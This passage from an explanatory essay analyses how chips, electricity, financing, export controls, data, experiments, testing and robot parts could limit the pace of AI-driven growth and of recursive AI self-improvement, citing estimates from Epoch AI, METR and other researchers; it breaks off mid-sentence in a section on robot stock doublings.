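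Growth could slow before then, because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, a new data centre takes one to two years, and an investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will want to see what each stage earns before they fund the next, and each stage will take longer than the last to show its earnings.

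At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to account for the longer lead times, but noted that the delay might be shorter. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money.

A year later, there was little sign of the slowdown in spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The argument applies better to chip factories, because TSMC's large increases in investment will mostly take effect in 2028 and 2029, and no customer can speed that up much now.

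### How many AI workers the chips could run

A short formula turns computing capacity into a number of AI workers running at the same time:

$$N = \frac{C \times u}{2 \times P \times r}$$

$C$ is the number of operations all the chips together can perform per second, and $u$ is the share of those operations that goes into useful output. $P$ is the number of active parameters, the learned numbers that a model uses to produce each token. $r$ is the number of tokens each worker produces per second. The factor of 2 is needed because each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token.

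Ten million H100-equivalents, each doing $10^{15}$ operations per second, give $C = 10^{22}$. If $u = 0.1$, $P$ = 200 billion and $r = 10$, the chips do $10^{21}$ useful operations per second and each worker needs $4 \times 10^{12}$, so the chips can run 250 million workers.

A tenfold change in any of these figures changes the number of workers the chips can support tenfold. If the model were ten times larger, each worker needed ten times as many tokens, and only 1% of operations were useful, the same chips would support 250,000 workers. If instead the model were ten times smaller and each worker needed a tenth as many tokens, they would support 25 billion.

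Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides better inputs. It estimates how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all had run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI adjusted the estimate to match more than 100 real tests and assumed users want at least 35 tokens per second.

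The table adds the value of $u$ that these results imply, based on the chips' speed at 4-bit arithmetic. The two chip types made up about 40% of the world's capacity, and Epoch AI expects capacity for a given model to grow 3.4-fold a year. The last column scales up the number of workers to account for both this share and this growth.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output tokens per second, end of 2025 | Implied u | Workers on these chips, end of 2025 | Workers on all AI chips, end of 2026 |
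|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 3% | 570 million | 4.9 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.9% | 170 million | 1.5 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.08% | 14 million | 120 million |

The amount of text the AI has to read makes a fortyfold difference. A short question is like the first row, while an agent working through a large set of documents or a long program is more like the last.

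Memory explains part of this. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second from its memory, so it needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read all of Kimi K2.6, which takes up about 500 gigabytes. It must read the whole model again for each new token, but one reading serves every user at once. Each user also has a separate stored context, which takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and grows with the length of the text, so the rack can serve far fewer long jobs than short ones. The chips also have to process all that text before they write anything, and this work doesn't count as output in $u$.

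Real workplaces give a rough idea of $r$. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. That averages 12 tokens per second over 24 hours, close to the value in the first example. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, or 290 per second.

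In the middle row of the table, all the chips at the end of 2026 could supply about 4.4 billion people at Meta's rate, which is more than the world's workforce. At Apple's limit, they could supply about 180 million. Both figures fall by roughly 90% for a model ten times as large. Epoch AI thinks the best closed models are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6.

The least favourable realistic case is probably a very large model doing long jobs. If the model had ten times as many active parameters, the 120 million workers in the last row would fall to about 12 million. Working 168 hours a week, they would put in as many hours as 50 million full-time workers, nearly a third of the number of people employed in the United States. This would expand the workforce enormously, but not enough to do most of the world's work.

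Even these numbers are too high in one respect, because they assume that every chip is available for such work. Companies also use chips to train models, run research experiments and choose which posts to show people on social media. The formula also leaves out the quality of the work. An AI worker that has to try a job five times uses five times the compute, and a person may still have to check the result. The most important unknown in the calculation may be how many tokens a unit of useful work takes, which nobody has measured well, according to *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*.

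These errors matter less than they seem to because capacity grows quickly. At 3.4-fold growth a year, capacity increases tenfold in less than two years, so if the true number of workers is a tenth of the estimate, chips delay the change by about two years. If the chip industry couldn't keep up that pace and growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be closer to six years.

### Electricity

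By late 2025, AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI, but computing capacity grows faster, so total electricity use keeps rising.

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, twice as much as today. It attributed about three quarters of the increase to AI. AI's share of the increase would therefore be roughly 375 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of 43 gigawatts.

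This is hard to reconcile with what companies plan to spend. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, cost about $35 billion and can draw 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. At New Carlisle's price, the two years' spending would pay for about 55 gigawatts of data centres. Some of the money will go on other things, and data centres don't always run at full power. But unless many projects are late, AI could reach much of the agency's 2030 figure a year or two early.

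The agency does expect delays. It names grid connections, power equipment, chip packaging and memory as limits, and says that the projects planned in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can support. Before connecting a large data centre, a grid operator has to check whether its lines and transformers can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. The queue for connections makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because developers may apply in several places for a single project.

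Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power. The first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, ran partly on gas turbines that xAI brought to the site, which helped it open quickly. Residents objected to the pollution, and such opposition can delay a project or force it to move. Companies can also reopen old power plants, such as the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, or agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

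AI companies can afford to pay extra for electricity. At the end of 2025, the world's chips could have run about 36 million AI workers on the longest jobs in the table, with each worker using just over half an H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres draw about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or about 600 watts per worker. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs six cents an hour. The chips and buildings for each worker, at New Carlisle's price, cost about 80 cents an hour when spread over four years. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 14%. Electricity limits AI mainly through the time it takes to connect a site, and companies have good reason to spend heavily on shortening that time.

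### Paying for it

The five biggest cloud companies used to pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that their investment was on track to exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so the pace of building depends more on how willing investors are to fund it.

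Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. On 15 October, shares fell sharply in companies including Samsung, SK Hynix and the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron. 박 cites doubts about returns and funding, the prospect of higher interest rates, and calls to slow down AI development. TSMC said the same day that it saw no sign of weakening demand. Its statement is reassuring about 2027, because cloud companies have already ordered much of what they will install then, but it is weaker evidence about demand in 2029.

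Computing capacity would still increase for some time if investment stopped growing. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips became 30% more cost-effective, as they have in a typical year, sales in 2027 would add about 43 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 53 million, an increase of 80%. A real slump might help ordinary firms for a while, because data centre owners short of customers would rent out their chips cheaply. It would limit capacity later, because it would confirm the fears of a slump at TSMC and the memory makers, and they would build less.

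AI investment of $1 trillion a year is already about 3% of American GDP, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't keep doubling unless AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically. Explosive-growth models include this effect as a loop in which AI's output pays for more AI. For investment to keep growing at its recent pace, that loop has to start working within a few years and replace investors' optimism as the main driver.

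### China and export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and loosened them later that year. Sellers of the more powerful H200 now need a licence and have to show that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines.

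Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Smuggling has narrowed the gap a little. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute.

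China's best models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from its computing capacity. The leading open models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. But China has a seventh of the United States' compute, so it could run only about a seventh as many copies of the same model. A country in this position might match its rival's research but still spread AI through its economy more slowly, unless it relied on smaller models.

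The export controls have probably redistributed compute more than they have reduced it. When they closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory, American chip designers took up the supply. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports strict controls and has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but Stratechery argues that China should be able to buy from Nvidia and even from TSMC. If AI gave the United States a decisive military advantage, China would have a strong reason to destroy TSMC's factories and could do so with missiles alone. Losing them would set back the spread of AI everywhere, since even the chips TSMC makes in Arizona have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

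### Efficiency against demand

The compute needed for a given task is falling quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of this comes from better chips, but much comes from smaller models that match larger ones from a year earlier. Memory is also improving. Epoch AI found that capacity for the kind of work agents do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

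When AI tasks need less compute, people run more of them. If each task needs a tenth of the compute but people run thirty times as many, total use still triples. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed a similar effect in Britain, where more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while supply has been growing 3.4-fold. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of those tokens come from small models, which need much less compute.

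Demand for AI computing power seems to have exceeded supply in early 2026. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%, and Anthropic reduced the amount customers could use at busy times. But demand doesn't always keep up with supply. The heaviest spenders in Ramp's data spent less in August, even though tokens had become much cheaper.

Compute should soon stop limiting work that AI can already do, such as summarising documents. People need only so many summaries, and each one takes less compute as AI becomes more efficient. The shortage could last for years for the newest abilities, which usually need the largest models and the longest jobs, because each gain in efficiency makes more ambitious work practical.

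A compute shortage also affects who gets to use the best models. When prices are high, most of the compute goes to the customers who gain the most per hour of use, at present mainly software companies. A law firm or a hospital may have to wait a year or two until a smaller model can do the same work.

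## How data, experiments and testing limit the pace of innovation

With enough chips, AI could make thinking cheap and plentiful. But developing a drug, a car or a better AI model also requires running experiments, collecting data and testing, and faster thinking doesn't automatically speed these up.

Suppose thinking takes up a share $f$ of a project's time and AI makes it $k$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

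$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+\frac{f}{k}}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it matches the weak-links model with an elasticity of 0.5. The speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-f)$, however large $k$ becomes.

A mathematician might spend 19 months finding a proof and colleagues another month checking it, so $f$, the share of the time spent thinking, is 0.95. If AI thinks 100 times as fast, the 20 months shrink to about five weeks, most of it checking. If a computer can check the proof in a day, the whole project takes about a week. A drug might take two years to design and eight to test in animals and people, so $f$ is 0.2. The same AI would shorten the project from ten years to just over eight.

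| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

The formula treats the slow part as fixed, but often it isn't. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Designing it faster would have saved two days at most. But vaccines usually take about a decade, and this one was quicker because the company overlapped steps that normally follow one another, governments paid for much of the work in advance, and infections were so common that the main trial produced results within months. In any field, the pace of innovation depends heavily on whether better planning can shorten or replace experiments.

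### Experiments in AI research

AI researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method helps. They train one model with it and one without it, then compare the two. Small models take little compute to train, but a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers repeat the promising tests at larger sizes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

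Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Whether the loop could run away without new chips depends largely on how well extra thinking can make up for a fixed amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They gathered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They then fitted the equation

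$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = c + s\,\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the price of compute, $c$ is a constant and $s$ is the elasticity of substitution. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should respond by buying far more compute per employee.

When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in raw operations, they estimated $s$ at 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to chip prices leads a company to use 28% more compute per employee, so compute wouldn't hold back a loop of self-improvement. They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. The largest models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though chips got cheaper. Under this assumption,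 they estimated $s$ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $s$ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. The assumption also fits poorly with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

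### The case that compute would bind late

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who worked on the six-year simulation of explosive growth, argues that compute would probably not slow the loop until its late stages. He asks how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited thinking but no more compute than today. If thinking and compute matter equally at the start, the maximum speed-up is $2^{s/(1-s)}$.

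| Elasticity between thinking and compute | Maximum speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | No limit |

With a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress only so much. Economists' estimates of how easily labour and capital substitute for each other elsewhere in the economy mostly imply a maximum speed-up of between 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts that it is even as low as 30, so he thinks the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. Each gain in efficiency would also let the same chips run more experiments. Studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, whereas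 AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.

He also argues against the idea that only large experiments count. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has been falling for a decade. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is his best argument because its evidence comes from AI development itself. It is strong evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a mild one, since AI companies were hiring quickly and the extra researchers could have made up for the drop in experiments.

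Davidson's minimum of 10 is a judgement based on talking to AI researchers and thinking through what they could do. Compute could also matter earlier than he suggests. With 1,000 times as much thinking, the same model gives a 32-fold speed-up at an elasticity of 1 but only a tenfold one at 0.83. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a smaller jump and give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would squeeze more than three years of recent progress into one.

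### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also tests each model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

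OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. It added that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at both OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the problems and judge the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

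The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz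 (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers have to become much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Models improve through both training compute and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both thinking and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed, and researchers have to become roughly four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

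Amdahl's law fits these figures about as well as Cotra's square-root rule does. If thinking took up 70% of research time, making it 12 times as fast would speed up research as a whole by a factor of 2.8, compared with 3.5 under the square-root rule. But making it 100 times as fast would speed up research by a factor of 3.3 under Amdahl's law and 10 under the square-root rule. We therefore can't tell from the acceleration so far whether compute will stop the next one.

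Cunningham and colleagues looked for the point at which progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, and in the past this has taken about 2.7 times as much research effort. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort 2.7-fold, or by about 15% per point. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, models gained roughly 16 points, while the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about nothing to fourfold. That is an increase of 9% per point, which is below the 15% required.

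If the later figure of twelvefold is accurate, it would pass the threshold provided models had gained fewer than about seven points in the meantime. But making researchers faster doesn't raise research effort by the same factor, because their experiments still need compute. Some tasks may also require people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating AI that does more research per chip from AI that can take over more kinds of research. Cheaper AI labour doesn't remove the human tasks, so the loop also depends on AI continuing to take them over.

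### Text, practice tasks and records of work

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would probably use it up between 2026 and 2032. In 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the middle estimate.

Developers have therefore turned to synthetic data, which is text written by models. A model that learns from this text indiscriminately also learns the mistakes in it, so developers need a way to pick out the good answers. Computers can often do this in mathematics and programming. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a model by setting it problems and rewarding correct answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a mathematics competition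 rose from 16% to 71%. Developers now build large collections of tasks that can be checked automatically, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests.

Researchers disagree about how far this solves the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite one who thinks that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, and others who think better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. If the first view is right, a shortage of data could stall the whole field. Cunningham and colleagues see better filtering of web text as a one-off gain, whereas developers can keep making new practice tasks, perhaps with AI's help. The disagreement is hard to settle because AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data.

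For ordinary jobs, the scarcest data may be records of how people do the work. A law firm keeps the motion it filed, but rarely the arguments its lawyers considered and dropped, or the phone call that changed their strategy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, adds that trade secrets and privacy prevent developers from getting much of what is written down. A computer also can't easily grade a practice task in legal strategy, because the result depends on a judge and an opponent.

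Using AI at work could create some of the missing records. When a lawyer corrects an agent's draft, the correction shows what information the agent lacked. The AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to extract anything useful from them. But the records would come mainly from people and firms that had already adopted AI, and developers could use them only if those people and firms allowed it.

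### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can learn some things only by using a product in real conditions. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Learning about new drugs or economic policies can require experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies won't, and shouldn't, let developers expand such experiments quickly.

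Self-driving cars have gone through many rounds of testing, each only as large as safety allowed. In 2004, the American military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got further than about seven miles. Five finished a similar race the next year. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix, 16 years after the first desert race.

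Accidents ended some competitors' efforts. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. In 2023, a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

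Waymo has expanded quickly since then. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, doubling about every seven months. By early 2026 it had roughly 3,000 cars and served six American metropolitan areas. It was still small for a transport business, however. At its February rate it would provide about 21 million rides a year, while Uber arranged more than 11 billion in 2024.

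The AI Futures Project blames the long development on poor data efficiency, and sees no reason why AI couldn't come to learn from less data than people need. That may be right about learning to drive, but a company also has to find out whether its cars are safe. About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles on American roads. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths in $n$ miles would be about $e^{-rn}$, where $r$ is the death rate per mile. To bring that chance below 5%, the cars have to drive

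$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Researchers at RAND published this calculation in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover the distance, even if they had learned to drive perfectly in an afternoon. Three thousand cars would take five months, but a company would have to put 3,000 unproven cars on the road to find out. This is the limit on the size of each round that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

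Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, less than half the distance RAND estimated was needed to compare death rates. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance. Simulation can also replace some driving, but only for problems that somebody thinks to simulate. It can miss unexpected ones, such as when Waymo's cars kept a neighbourhood awake by honking at one another in a car park at night.

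Society has reason to demand more evidence from self-driving software than from a teenager, who gets a licence after a short test. People already know roughly how teenagers drive, and each teenager drives only one car, while a fault in Waymo's software could appear in thousands of cars on the same day.

Waymo needed 11 years to open its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars weren't good enough before then, and better data efficiency would probably have saved many of those years. Waymo added each of the next few cities much faster, so what it learned in one place did carry over to others. The time needed for testing is harder to shorten, but it causes delays mainly where mistakes are dangerous. A company can try out an AI that drafts memos with all its staff in a week, because someone can read a bad memo and throw it away.

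### Mathematics, software and medicine

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues warned that AI could solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while making slow progress in messier fields. AI has since proved some famous conjectures. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so almost all the work is thinking.

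Software is nearly as favourable, because tests can show within minutes whether a fix works. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But these tests can't show whether customers want the product, so product development speeds up less than programming does.

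In medicine, testing takes years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, in about 18 months. It settled on the drug in early 2021 and in 2025 published the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients. Larger trials normally follow before a drug reaches the market.

AI could still increase the number of new drugs, even if each one takes as long as before. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successful drugs. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this gain because it measures only how long a single project takes.

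In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei considers the returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other factors also limit progress. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, and laws that protect people. He expects these to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them, for example by inventing better laboratory methods. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

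Some delays in biology do seem to come from a lack of ideas. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Many AI researchers working on the problem might have found that use much sooner. Amodei also argues that some drug trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and a small effect takes more patients to detect than a large one.

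But his timetable leaves little time for testing new treatments. A tenfold speed-up would require the ten-year drug project to finish in one year, so its eight years of tests would have to fit into less than 12 months. If the tests took as long as they do now, a drug that AI designed in 2027 would reach patients in about 2035, even if many other drugs were tested at the same time. Trials can show within months whether a vaccine against a fast-spreading infection works, but testing a drug meant to delay dementia by five years would take longer unless researchers find an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts who will become ill.

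## How fast robots and factories could be built

An AI system that runs only on computers can't do physical work, such as turning a hospital patient over in bed. *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey Global Institute report (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), estimates that work with a physical component takes up about 35% of American working hours. About 40% of workers, including drivers, cooks and builders, spend more than half their working day on physical tasks.

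Much of the other 65% still has to be done in person. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to sort the tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations, and found that a person could do only 34% of them remotely. Most of the gap between 65% and 34% is probably work like teaching a class or serving in a shop. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had earlier found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs pay 46% of all wages. By that count, just over half of American wages go to jobs that AI can't fully take over without a body.

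Epoch AI nevertheless expects enormous growth from automating remote work alone. If the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person tasks were 0.5, output would roughly double once half the displaced workers had moved to in-person work, which agrees with the weak-links formula. Epoch AI thinks an increase of over tenfold is more likely, partly because GDP fell by only 9% when about a third of American workers began working from home in 2020. But those people mostly continued their usual office work, while nurses and warehouse packers still worked on site. The small fall in GDP is therefore weak evidence of how well remote work can replace physical work.

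Growth beyond that needs machines that can do physical work. Warehouses can use wheeled robots and car plants can use fixed arms, but hospitals and kitchens have doors, shelves and tools that suit a human body. Humanoid robots could work there without any rebuilding. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that people see the human shape and wrongly assume the robot can do everything a human can (Deccan Herald, *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*).

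### Robots in 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

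Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from almost nothing. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, about as many as the whole world made in 2025. These counts are rough. For the first half, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also gives an estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

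Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together took about 4,000 robots in six months. MERICS, a German research institute, quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, as saying that even in Chinese factories humanoids are "only half as efficient as humans".

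Humanoid robots are also expensive. Yee and colleagues put the price of an advanced, safe humanoid in the United States at $150,000 to $500,000, and think it would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale use. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd is more optimistic about cost. He starts from a price of about $100,000 per robot and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production would then bring the price down to about $10,000. He also assumes that each robot works day and night for three years and that annual maintenance costs a third of the robot's price.

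On those assumptions, a $100,000 robot costs $7.60 an hour. If it works half as fast as a person, the equivalent of an hour of human work costs about $15, excluding electricity and the AI that controls the robot. With a $10,000 robot, that cost falls to $1.50. If the $100,000 robot wears out after one year instead of three, the cost rises to $30. Few humanoids have worked long enough to show which lifespan is realistic.

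### Gears and magnets

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, identify reducers as the robot part most likely to run short. A reducer is a compact set of precise gears that trades a motor's speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The paper's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only about 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought every one.

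Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force and position of a joint, would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Supplies of cameras, batteries and bearings are large enough for far more robots. Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors with gears, called reducers) in each hand, and if other makers copied this, each robot might need three times as many reducers as Denain and Rivière assume.

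Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if useful robots caused a surge in demand, which would be enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year.

The supply of rare-earth magnets could limit robot production, at first for political reasons and later because of the quantities needed. The compact motors in a robot's joints usually contain these magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for some of them, and Elon Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. If a humanoid needs about 3 kilograms of magnets, a million robots would use 3,000 tonnes, or about 1.5% of the roughly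 200,000 tonnes the world makes each year. A billion robots would use 15 years of that output.

### Ten doublings

The time a stock of robots takes to grow from $N_0$ to $N_1$ is

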